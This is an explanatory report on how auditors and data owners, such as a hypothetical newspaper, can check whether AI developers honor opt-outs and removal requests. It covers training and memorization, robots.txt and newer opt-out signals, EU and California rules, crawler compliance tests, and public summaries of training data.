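# Verifying that trained AI models honor data owners' preferences

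## What data owners ask for and what counts as verification

Developers train large AI models on text, images and code gathered mostly from the public web. Few of the people behind that material agreed to this use beforehand, and some object once they learn of it. A newspaper, a website operator or a person whose address appears in an old forum post may ask a developer to leave their data out of training, to remove it from a finished model, or to stop the model from repeating it. The term *data owner* covers anyone with a recognized claim over training data, even if they don't legally own it.

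A developer may honor a data owner's preference but be unable to show it, or may falsely claim to have honored it. An *auditor*, meaning any party other than the developer that tests whether a claim about a model is true, has to tell these cases apart, often with little evidence.

Suppose a newspaper has 10,000 articles online, and other sites have copied many of them, some with permission and some without. A developer collects the articles and the copies, trains a model on them and releases it. The newspaper announces that it refuses AI training only after the model's release.

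### From web page to finished model

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes large snapshots made this way, and many training datasets are selections from them. The processing that follows is well documented for Apertus, a family of language models that Swiss universities released with its code and data recipes. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) started from crawls made between 2013 and 2024. They dropped pages from sites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and in nine languages discarded the 5% of documents that a classifier scored as most toxic.

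In pretraining, the next stage, the developers cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of instructions, answers and preferences to turn it into an assistant. To deploy it, they either publish it for download or run it inside a product, where other software can screen its inputs and outputs.

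The newspaper's articles can enter this pipeline several times. The English web datasets used to train Apertus are partly overlapping selections from Common Crawl, so one article may appear in more than one of them. It may also appear under the address of every site that copied it. Until pretraining begins, each copy is ordinary text in a file, which anyone with access can search for and delete.

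### Why a trained model has no file to delete

Training turns the text into *weights*, the numbers that determine a model's output. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion of them. In its simplest form, each training step takes a batch of text $B_t$, measures how badly the current weights $w_t$ predict it, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t, B_t)$$

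Here $L$ is the prediction error, $\nabla L$ its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ a small number that sets the step size. An article in the batch contributes to one such shift. Millions of other documents move the same weights, so no weight belongs to that article alone. Nobody can simply subtract the article's contribution afterwards, because every later step starts from weights the article has already altered.

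*AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) describes training as a path through the space of possible weights, with each example bending the path a little. For very simple models, it is possible to calculate exactly where the path would have led without a given example. For large networks, even a good estimate is hard. Retraining from scratch avoids the problem, but it is enormously expensive, and the new model may behave differently enough to disrupt software that relies on the old one. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers therefore typically use "removing data from a model" to mean training a new model without that data.

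The weights may retain enough to reproduce the article, even though no file holds it. This is called *memorization*, which means the model has kept a specific passage as well as general patterns of language. *Extraction* means getting such a passage back out. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) recounts an extreme case, in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book from a short snippet of its opening. The same model produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost word for word when prompted with only the novel's first sentence.

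Models do not reproduce most of their training text this way. At roughly a thousand tokens each, the newspaper's 10,000 articles would make up less than a millionth of a training set the size of Apertus's. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Divija Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, relies on this kind of dilution to argue that retraining for a single person's request is unlikely to improve privacy much, provided that the training was lawful and tests show no memorization. The newspaper is a harder case because copies of its articles repeat the same text, which tends to make memorization more likely. The Llama result is also a reason not to infer safety from a small share of the data.

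Developers can also reduce memorization during training. Apertus's developers left about one token in fifty out of the error calculation, which breaks up long verbatim passages. The passages still influenced the weights, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages they had planted in the data up to 128 times.

### Exclusion, removal and suppression

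Three promises are easy to confuse. *Exclusion* keeps data out of a training run. *Removal* eliminates data's influence on a trained model. *Suppression* stops a model from outputting data that still influences its weights.

An opt-out usually excludes data only from training runs that have not begun. LinkedIn told its users that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place" (Fortune, 2024). Under the terms in Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user's earlier chats stay in finished models and in training already under way. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), which describes a Polish model, calls its developers' policy retroactive, but after a late objection they remove the material only from the data for future versions. If the newspaper opted out under any of these policies, the existing model would not change.

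Excluding the articles from the next training run may not remove their influence even from the next model. For example, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the developers made the Apertus 1.5 models of July 2026 by continuing training from the 1.0 weights, adding 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one. An article filtered out of the new tokens could still influence the 1.5 models if it was in the 1.0 training data. Swiss AI says it tries to meet data protection deletion requests by updating its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. Those releases remove the data's influence only if they start from weights that were not trained on that data.

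Even if the developer does start from scratch, the new model may still produce the text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token sequences that a model completed exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact match from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. With stricter filters, which also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the sequences that models still completed had near-duplicates in the data, and others were predictable patterns such as counting. The 40% applies to text that a model had already memorized, so it is weak evidence about an average article, but the newspaper does have to worry about near-duplicates. Bogen and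 colleagues describe a similar case with images. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the pictures included people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

Suppression has the opposite gap. A filter on a model's output can block an article without changing the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the filter gets the unfiltered text. For the first Apertus release, the developers planned to answer requests about personal data with a filter that users would download and apply. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509* still lists no such filter as available. A filter also needs some record of what to block, so a developer who wants to keep 10,000 articles out of a product's answers may have to retain the text that the newspaper wanted removed.

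Poor performance isn't a sign that data has been removed either. Achille and colleagues observe that a model that has forgotten one photograph of a dog should answer like a model that was never trained on that photograph, not start calling the dog a cat. A chatbot that gives garbled answers to every question about the newspaper fails the same standard.

Several laws are relevant to these promises. EU copyright law lets rightholders opt their works out of text and data mining. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, though it is disputed whether that right applies to trained models. The EU AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to publish summaries of their training data. In some cases, regulators may seek to have improperly collected data, or a whole model built with it, deleted.

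### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by how much of a system the auditor can examine. The four access levels that matter for data owners largely follow that scheme.

With *outputs only*, or black-box access, the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the actual system on inputs the auditor chooses. It is the natural way to test suppression, but it cannot separate a filter from the model behind it. If a product does not print an article, the auditor cannot tell whether the developer removed the article's influence or only blocked the text. Some developers also reveal the probability of each token, a small amount of internal information that Casper and colleagues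 count as grey-box access.

An auditor who has the models from before and after a claimed removal can measure what it altered. The later model alone gives no baseline, because if it cannot continue an article, the earlier one may not have been able to either.

White-box access, which means access to the model's weights and internal activity, permits stronger attacks. The auditor can trace how the output depends on each weight, inspect the internal activity, or train the model a little further to see whether dormant material resurfaces. White-box access typically does not include the training data.

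*Training records* are the datasets, code, settings and documentation from development, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. In their comparison, only this level allows an auditor to evaluate the data, but on its own it doesn't allow any test of the model's behavior. The levels therefore can't be ranked from least to most access. An auditor with all of a model's weights might still not know whether the newspaper had agreed to anything. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that no amount of querying reveals whether people consented to the use of their data.

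Evidence from outputs can also mislead about whether an article was in the training data. A failed extraction does not show that the article was absent, because the model may have memorized it even if no prompt brings it out. A model may also complete an article that the developer excluded, as in the retraining experiment, so a successful completion does not quite show that the article was present.

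Kota writes that developers can guarantee exclusion and have it audited today, while unlearning (changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been used) is not yet reliable or verifiable enough for compliance. The point about exclusion holds only if the auditor has the training records, and the newspaper rarely will. Apertus is an example of how much such records help. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) discloses that version 1.5 uses data from as late as April 2026 but the same January 2025 list of blocked sites as version 1. Anyone can therefore work out that a newspaper that first blocked AI crawlers in the summer of 2025 would not be on the list. An outsider would struggle to find such a gap in a closed model.

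### What the newspaper might want to prove

The newspaper's refusal could lead to several different claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| The developer trained the existing model on the articles | Training records, or failing those, statistical tests on the model's outputs |
| Copies from other sites went in as well | A search of the full training data that also catches near-copies |
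| The next model's training leaves out the articles and the copies | Records of the new run, including which weights it started from |
| The existing model no longer carries the articles' influence | The models before and after the change, the weights, and a comparison with a model trained without the articles |
| The product will not reproduce the articles | Outputs, for whatever prompts the auditor thinks to try |

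Every row depends on what counts as one of the articles. A common rule is to look for a shared run of *n* consecutive tokens. To check whether test questions had leaked into training data, developers used runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Requiring a long run misses lightly edited copies, while requiring only a short one flags stock phrases. Liu and colleagues built fine-tuning datasets that shared no such run with a chosen text but still led a model to complete that text word for word. A developer could do the same with the newspaper's articles and correctly state, under the agreed rule, that none of them was in the data.

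## Opt-out signals and registries

A developer's software can act on a refusal only if the data owner identifies the data, names the uses they refuse, and records both in a place the software will check. Keller (2024), in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, a brief for the European think tank Open Future, adds another element, the developer's response after finding the refusal. Existing methods differ mainly in how they identify data and describe uses, and most leave the response to the developer.

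### Ways to record a refusal

The most common method is robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. It dates from 1994, long before anyone worried about AI training, and became a formal standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2022. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler and Common Crawl's, the newspaper would publish these lines:

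```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The newspaper has to know the name of every crawler it wants to keep out, and add new ones as they appear. The rule covers only fetching, so if one crawler collects pages for both a search index and AI training, the newspaper must allow both uses or block both. The rule is also only a request, and a crawler can download the page anyway.

Other methods let site owners refuse particular uses instead of particular crawlers. With the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), a site can refuse text and data mining, the EU's legal term for automated analysis of text and data. It can declare the refusal in a separate file, in the header its server sends with each page, or in a tag inside the page. Text and data mining covers far more than training chatbots, so the refusal may be broader than a publisher wants. Keller notes that many rightholders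 object to generative AI but still want search engines to find their work.

The network company Cloudflare introduced Content Signals in September 2025. It adds a line to robots.txt that lets a site state separately whether it allows its pages to be used for search, for AI training, and as input to a trained model answering a question. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in training data would write `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`.

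The company Spawning offered two more ways to opt out. Its ai.txt file worked like robots.txt, except that developers were supposed to check it when they trained a model, which is often long after the crawl. Its Do Not Train registry let creators list their works in a central database. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) reports that both ended when Spawning apparently stopped operating in the summer of 2025. Anyone who had recorded a refusal only with Spawning would have to record it again elsewhere.

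### Web addresses and works

Robots.txt, TDMRep and Content Signals normally apply to web addresses, so whoever controls a site sets the rules for everything on it. Suppose a news aggregator has copied 2,000 of a newspaper's 10,000 articles. If the newspaper's robots.txt blocks crawlers and the aggregator's allows them, a crawler can obey both and still collect the 2,000 articles. If the aggregator has permission to republish, the newspaper could require a matching opt-out in the license. It can't do this with a site that copied without asking.

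The alternative is to identify the work itself. A photographer can embed a refusal in an image file's metadata, which stays in the file until someone removes it, as many platforms do. Software can also calculate a code from the content, such as the International Standard Content Code. The owner enters the code in a registry, and a developer calculates codes for the items in its dataset and looks them up. This works regardless of where a copy was found, even for data the developer collected years ago.

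Content codes suit photographs, songs and e-books better than news. Keller considers them a poor fit for news websites because editors update articles and the web pages around them change. He also wrote in 2024 that nobody had tested these codes on datasets with billions of items. How well a code survives light editing depends on how the software calculates it, so the newspaper would face the same trade-off as with matching runs of words. A registry would also need staff to check that people registering works have the right to do so.

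For most of the newspaper's articles, then, the practical choice is a signal tied to its own web address, which doesn't cover the copies it can't control.

### The EU's rule

The EU has given these signals legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Article 4(3) excludes works whose rightholders have expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online material. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology.

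The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and to following other protocols that standards bodies adopt or that stakeholders generally agree on at EU level. Lawenda (2026) points out in *Who sets the consent signal?* that following the code doesn't prove compliance with copyright law, and that reservations in other appropriate forms remain valid.

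It is less clear which forms of opt-out are appropriate. Polish law specifies a machine-readable format with metadata, while Slovak law does not mention form. Lawenda describes a Dutch case in which an Amsterdam court found robots.txt insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. A Hungarian appeal court accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about search indexing.

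The leading German case is between photographer Robert Kneschke and LAION, a nonprofit that built a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The first court suggested that a reservation of rights written as an ordinary sentence in a website's terms might count as machine-readable. The appeal court was stricter. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* summarizes its view as requiring that software can act on the reservation in practice. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on December 17, 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

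The EU's highest court has not yet decided whether Article 4 covers the training of language models. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on November 3 in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, the court's adviser called the questions about training hypothetical because the publisher could not show that Google had trained on its articles, but he discussed them anyway.

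The European Commission has been trying since December 2025 to settle on a list of accepted protocols for reserving rights. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, it planned to consult stakeholders, hold workshops, publish the protocols that stakeholders generally agreed on, and review the list at least every two years. Keller criticized the Commission's starting point, a May 2025 study that included Spawning's discontinued tools and was too early to include Content Signals.

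*Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on the tech-industry site Disruptive Competition Project, reports that participants disagreed at the first workshop in June 2026 and that the Commission postponed the second. It complains that the Commission shut out tech trade associations and argues that none of the seven protocols under discussion is fit for purpose. The site speaks for companies that would have to comply, but its point that metadata is easy to strip matches Keller's. Lawenda found that the Commission had still not published a list by October 2026.

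A public EU registry also remains a proposal. In 2024 Keller outlined three ways to run one: through the Commission, through a nonprofit that stakeholders fund and govern, or as a network of linked private registries. He thought the network would be quickest to set up. In October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) called for both a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. It was a submission to the Commission's wider copyright consultation, which closed on November 3.

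### The shared token of October 2026

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honor a single robots.txt instruction against AI training. Anthropic told an IETF mailing list the same day that it had begun building support. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, specifies the method. The site operator writes an ordinary robots.txt rule, but puts a purpose where the name of a crawler would normally go:

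```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

These rules opt the whole site out of training except the press kit, because the more specific path takes precedence in robots.txt. The token isn't the name of any crawler, so software that doesn't recognize it skips the rules. A participating company looks for the token and applies the rules to training, whichever crawler fetched the page. The newspaper would no longer need to keep a list of those companies' crawlers.

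None of the four companies had the opt-out token working when they announced it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) lists their timetables. Starting February 1, 2027, Microsoft will honor the token as it crawls, and Google intends to start in early 2027. OpenAI promised support "in the coming months", and Anthropic gave no date.

The token is an individual draft, not an IETF standard. Anyone may submit such a draft, and this one expires in May 2027 unless Kelley renews it or the IETF takes it further. The IETF's AI Preferences working group has been developing its own vocabulary for preferences and its own way of attaching them to pages since early 2025, but missed its original August 2025 deadline after disputes over search and AI-generated answers. Cooper (2026) argues in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that formal status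 may matter little, because websites will use the token if the largest search and AI companies all read it.

Cooper also notes that there is no equivalent token for search, or for using a page to answer a question, which has become the main concern of many publishers. Companies will also differ in the scope they give the token. At Google it will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages, while OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes a signal about "foundational generative AI training". OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and says that its existing crawler controls will continue to apply.

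The token's value to the newspaper depends largely on whether these companies will also apply it to text they get from others, such as a Common Crawl snapshot or a licensed dataset. OpenAI has said it will publish details when it implements the signal. Until then, the companies' promise to honor the token is best understood as covering only pages on the newspaper's own site.

The token also makes violations harder to see. If the newspaper bans GPTBot by name, any visit from GPTBot to an article breaks the rule, and the newspaper can find the visit in its server records. With the token, a search crawler is still allowed to fetch every article, and those records don't show whether the company later trains on them.

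### How many sites refuse, and who decided

Lawenda, a researcher at a Polish supercomputing center, measured how often websites use these signals. In October 2026 he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl and reached 3,445,751 sites. He looked for robots.txt rules blocking a known AI crawler from the whole site, tags such as Content Signals and TDMRep, and plain-language refusals in a few standard files.

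Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, refused AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Robots.txt rules and Content Signals accounted for more than 93% of refusals in every country, and TDMRep for less than 2%.

Many site owners had not made the choice themselves. Lawenda compared each file with the templates that website platforms generate for their customers. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of Czech refusals and 71% of Slovak ones, compared with 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak refusals came from Shoptet, an e-commerce platform that now disallows training unless a shop owner changes the setting. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

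Opt-out rates depended heavily on the platform's default. On platforms that refuse training by default, between 60% and 95% of sites carried the refusal. Where owners had to switch it on, as with Squarespace or Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt, no more than 2.1% of sites carried it. Opt-out rates are therefore poor evidence of whether owners object to developers training on their sites. Courts have not settled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's own decision.

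Popular sites refuse far more often. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31% refused. Lawenda cites an earlier survey that found 48% of the top news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. So although few websites refuse, it would not be unusual for the newspaper to do so.

His main figures are probably too low, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler tend to be missing from Common Crawl's lists. To measure the gap, he drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's public registry and found that 4.3% of reachable sites refused training, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list. He also could not detect sites that block AI crawlers through their network provider, because those blocks don't appear in the files he collected.

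He also found that among sites with rules against AI crawlers, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Between 20% and 42% named the crawlers of just one company. If a newspaper blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not CCBot, its pages can still end up in a public archive that any AI developer can download.

### Whether crawlers obey

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested compliance on a busy website at their university. They put up four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first, the site's original file, allowed crawling of nearly everything. The second set a 30-second delay between pages, the third allowed crawling of only one section, and the fourth disallowed all crawling. At the university's request, the two strictest versions exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines.

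For the last version, the researchers calculated the share of a crawler's requests that went to robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to read. A crawler that requested nothing else would score 100%. For the version with one open section, they calculated the share of requests that went to either that section or robots.txt.

| Crawler | Operator says it obeys robots.txt | Requests within the rules, one section open | Requests within the rules, whole site closed |
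|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0% | 3% |

These results are for one site in early 2025, and a low score doesn't always mean that a crawler's operator chose to ignore the rules. Apple states publicly that Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot when a robots.txt file doesn't mention Applebot. The test files gave Googlebot full access, which may well explain Applebot's score. The results for GPTBot and ChatGPT-User are harder to interpret, because both followed a complete ban perfectly but did poorly when one section stayed open. The complete ban is the relevant test for a newspaper that wants to close its whole site,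 and the training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic passed it.

During the complete ban, 15 of 47 crawlers did not request robots.txt at all. On three other university sites, examined separately, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked robots.txt at least once a week. A newspaper that changes its rules might therefore wait some time before every crawler reads the new version.

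Other evidence is also mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a smaller test in which seven AI crawlers visited a site. The six whose operators had promised to obey robots.txt did so, but Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, did not. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts a more serious accusation, made by Cloudflare in August 2025, that Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had banned its crawler by changing networks and using crawlers that did not identify themselves. If that account is right, a test that tracks only named crawlers would miss this behavior.

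### What a website's own records can show

A web server normally logs the time of each request, the page requested, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor's software gives. These logs are the main evidence a newspaper can collect without an AI developer's help. If they show a crawler downloading articles a week after the newspaper banned it, the newspaper has good evidence that someone ignored the ban.

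The log does not prove who sent a request, because any scraper can call itself GPTBot or Googlebot. The newspaper should therefore also check which network the request came from. Kim and colleagues found that 99.76% of GPTBot's traffic came from one Microsoft network, which makes a visit from elsewhere suspicious. They found signs of impersonation for 18 crawlers, though usually in only a handful of requests. A newer method called Web Bot Auth lets a crawler sign its requests cryptographically, so a website can confirm which operator sent them. An IETF working group adopted it in September 2026. Signatures identify honest crawlers more reliably, but an operator who wants to stay anonymous can leave a scraper's requests unsigned.

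Known crawlers made about 318,000 of the roughly 762,000 visits in the university's logs. The other 444,000 or so came from a mix of human readers and software that gave no recognizable name.

Even with a perfect record of visits, the newspaper couldn't tell whether a model was trained on its articles. The developer might have taken the text from the aggregator, Common Crawl or another company's dataset, or might have crawled the site years before the ban. In all of these cases, the log would show no visits from the developer's crawler after the ban. If the crawler did visit, the developer may have discarded the pages without training on them.

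Chowdhury's own proposal, terms.txt, shows that better web technology doesn't close this gap. A website would state its terms for each use, require a signed request from the crawler and keep a signed receipt for every page delivered. The receipt would prove that a named company had received an article under those terms. Chowdhury says explicitly that it would not prove what the company did with the article afterward, and leaves the question of training to contracts.

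A website can also block crawlers instead of asking them to stay away. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, offers blocking to its customers. It announced that, for domains joining from September 15, 2026, it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising. Blocking protects a site better than robots.txt does against crawlers that Cloudflare can recognize, but neither affects copies that already exist.

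Only the developer's training records contain the remaining information, and public summaries of training data show outsiders a small part of those records.

### Why a late refusal reaches only future models

Suppose the developer crawled the newspaper in March, began training in June and released the model in November. The newspaper adds its refusal to robots.txt in December. A crawler that returns in January will find the refusal and leave. But the developer still has the March copy, because crawlers only check robots.txt when they fetch a page, and the finished model is unchanged.

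EU law does not clearly require more. Article 4(2) of the Copyright Directive allows people who copied works under the exception to keep the copies for as long as text and data mining requires. The text does not directly address whether a later reservation cuts that period short.

The developer can still do better than the minimum by fetching the current robots.txt for every site in its stored data before each training run and dropping the pages of sites that now refuse. Keller recommended this kind of check in 2024, and the Apertus developers did something similar when they applied a list of refusals from January 2025 to crawls going back to 2013. The check works only if the developer has kept the web address of each page, and it misses copies at other addresses. A refusal made after the check has no effect until the next training run.

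Microsoft has told websites that use its older opt-out tags, NoArchive and NoCache, that from March 1, 2027, it will no longer treat those tags as a refusal of AI training. A newspaper that set them years ago would lose its opt-out unless it added the new token.

To verify that a developer respected a late refusal, an auditor needs three dates: when the refusal appeared, when the developer last checked for it, and when training began. The refusal's date is the easiest to establish from outside. A robots.txt file shows only the current rules, but web archives keep old versions. Lawenda used archived copies to find that Shoptet's refusal appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between early August and mid-September 2026. The auditor would need to get the other two dates from the developer.

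### California's deletion platform

California has created something closer to an enforceable registry, but for data brokers, which are businesses that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Under the state's Delete Act of 2023, a resident can use one state-run platform to send a deletion request to every registered broker. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check the platform at least every 45 days, delete matching records and keep deleting new information about the same person. From 2028, each broker must have an independent auditor check its compliance every three years.

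Unlike robots.txt, the request applies to data that the broker already holds. It also has a deadline, and someone other than the broker will eventually check compliance. An AI developer that honors the shared token has not promised to apply it to data it already holds, meet a deadline, or submit to outside checks.

The system depends on brokers' records containing names, email addresses and phone numbers, which software can use to match a request to a record and delete it. The newspaper's articles have no such identifier once other sites have copied and edited them, and the act covers personal information, not published journalism. It also generally doesn't apply to AI developers that don't sell personal data. Lawmakers could still apply the same timetable and audits to developers' stored training datasets, where someone can find and delete an article. They would need a different remedy for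 models that have already trained on it.

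## Public disclosures and searchable training data

The *provenance* of data is the record of where it came from, under what terms, and which training runs used it. It includes whether a developer trained on a newspaper's articles. Developers publish only some of this record.

### Five levels of disclosure

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures about training data into five levels. The first two describe the data, and the others give some form of access to it.

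| Level | What the developer provides | What the newspaper could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | Types and sources of data, size, cleaning steps, whether any of it is copyrighted or personal | That the developer used news articles |
| Supply chain information | When, how and from whom the developer got the data, and under what license or consent | Whether the developer licensed news, and from whom |
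| Membership access | A yes or no for any document that someone submits | Whether a given article is in the data |
| Subset access | Samples or portions of the data | Whether an article is in the visible portion |
| Full access | The entire dataset | Which articles are in the data, and which copies |

To find out whether its articles were used to train the model, the newspaper needs at least membership access. It could submit all 10,000 articles and learn whether each one was used, without seeing anyone else's text. It would still need supply chain information to learn whether the developer took an article from the newspaper's own site or from an aggregator. The answers would be more reliable for long, distinctive articles than for a two-line weather report that dozens of sites might have printed.

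According to Shen and colleagues, no current policy requires membership access. Laws meant to help copyright owners mostly require descriptions of training data. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a law's goal and the information it makes public a *specification gap*, one of three common fallacies in disclosure policy. The other two are the *enforcement gap*, when nobody ensures that developers publish accurate information, and the *impact gap*, when accurate information changes nothing because its readers can't understand it or act on it.

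### California's AB 2013

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law covers systems released as far back as 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. Developers must give the datasets' sources or owners, the kinds of data, the approximate number of data points, and the dates of collection and first use. They must also say whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal material and whether they bought or licensed any of them. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

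Shen and colleagues trace how lawmakers weakened the bill. An early version required "a description" of the datasets. After industry groups objected that the terms were vague and that the bill threatened trade secrets, lawmakers changed this to a high-level summary and accepted general ranges for the number of data points.

The resulting disclosures are brief. OpenAI lists publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic (AI-generated) data. Google issued one statement for all of its generative AI services, disclosing that datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's disclosure the most detailed of the three, but still not specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, by a blogger sympathetic to the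 industry on fair use, argues that Anthropic's disclosure fails to meet the spirit of the law. A newspaper could learn from all three only that its articles might be in any of the companies' models.

Developers have a financial reason to stay vague about their training data. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own and would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Admitting to the use of a particular work could invite a much more expensive copyright suit. Orr (2026) also notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright litigation has rewarded secrecy about training data.

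### The EU's template

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which requires different amounts of detail depending on how they got the data.

A developer that crawled web pages itself must name its crawlers, give the months in which they ran, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The developer must also name each free public dataset compiled by someone else, such as Common Crawl's, that makes up more than 3% of its public data of that type, for example text or images. If it licensed data from rightsholders, it only has to say so and give the types of data covered.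 It has to name other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known.

Suppose a large developer crawls 3 million domains, including the newspaper's. It must list 300,000 of them, and a site with 10,000 articles would probably qualify, because most sites are much smaller. A small company with the same crawl would list only 1,000 domains, which could easily leave out the newspaper. If either company got the articles from a Common Crawl snapshot instead, it would name Common Crawl and would not have to list the newspaper's domain. Articles that the crawler found on an aggregator's site would count toward the aggregator's domain.

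A newspaper that finds its domain on the list therefore learns that the developer used something from its site, but not which articles. If its domain isn't listed, the newspaper learns very little. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the summaries, will not check whether a developer used particular works.

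The form also has a field for how the developer respected opt-outs, but none for the date the developer last checked for them or the date training began. An auditor looking into a late refusal would need both dates.

The Commission justifies these limits by saying that a summary should be "generally comprehensive" without being technically detailed. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the result for accepting broad ranges where the think tank had proposed precise figures. The middle option for text, for example, runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

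### What developers have published in the EU

The duty to publish has applied to new models since August 2025, but the large developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

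The researchers scored each document on up to 242 criteria, such as whether it gave the provider's contact details. They gave each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted it by importance, and averaged the results into one score for transparency and another for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. Apertus, the Swiss model, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether the model was trained on public data by saying that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information.

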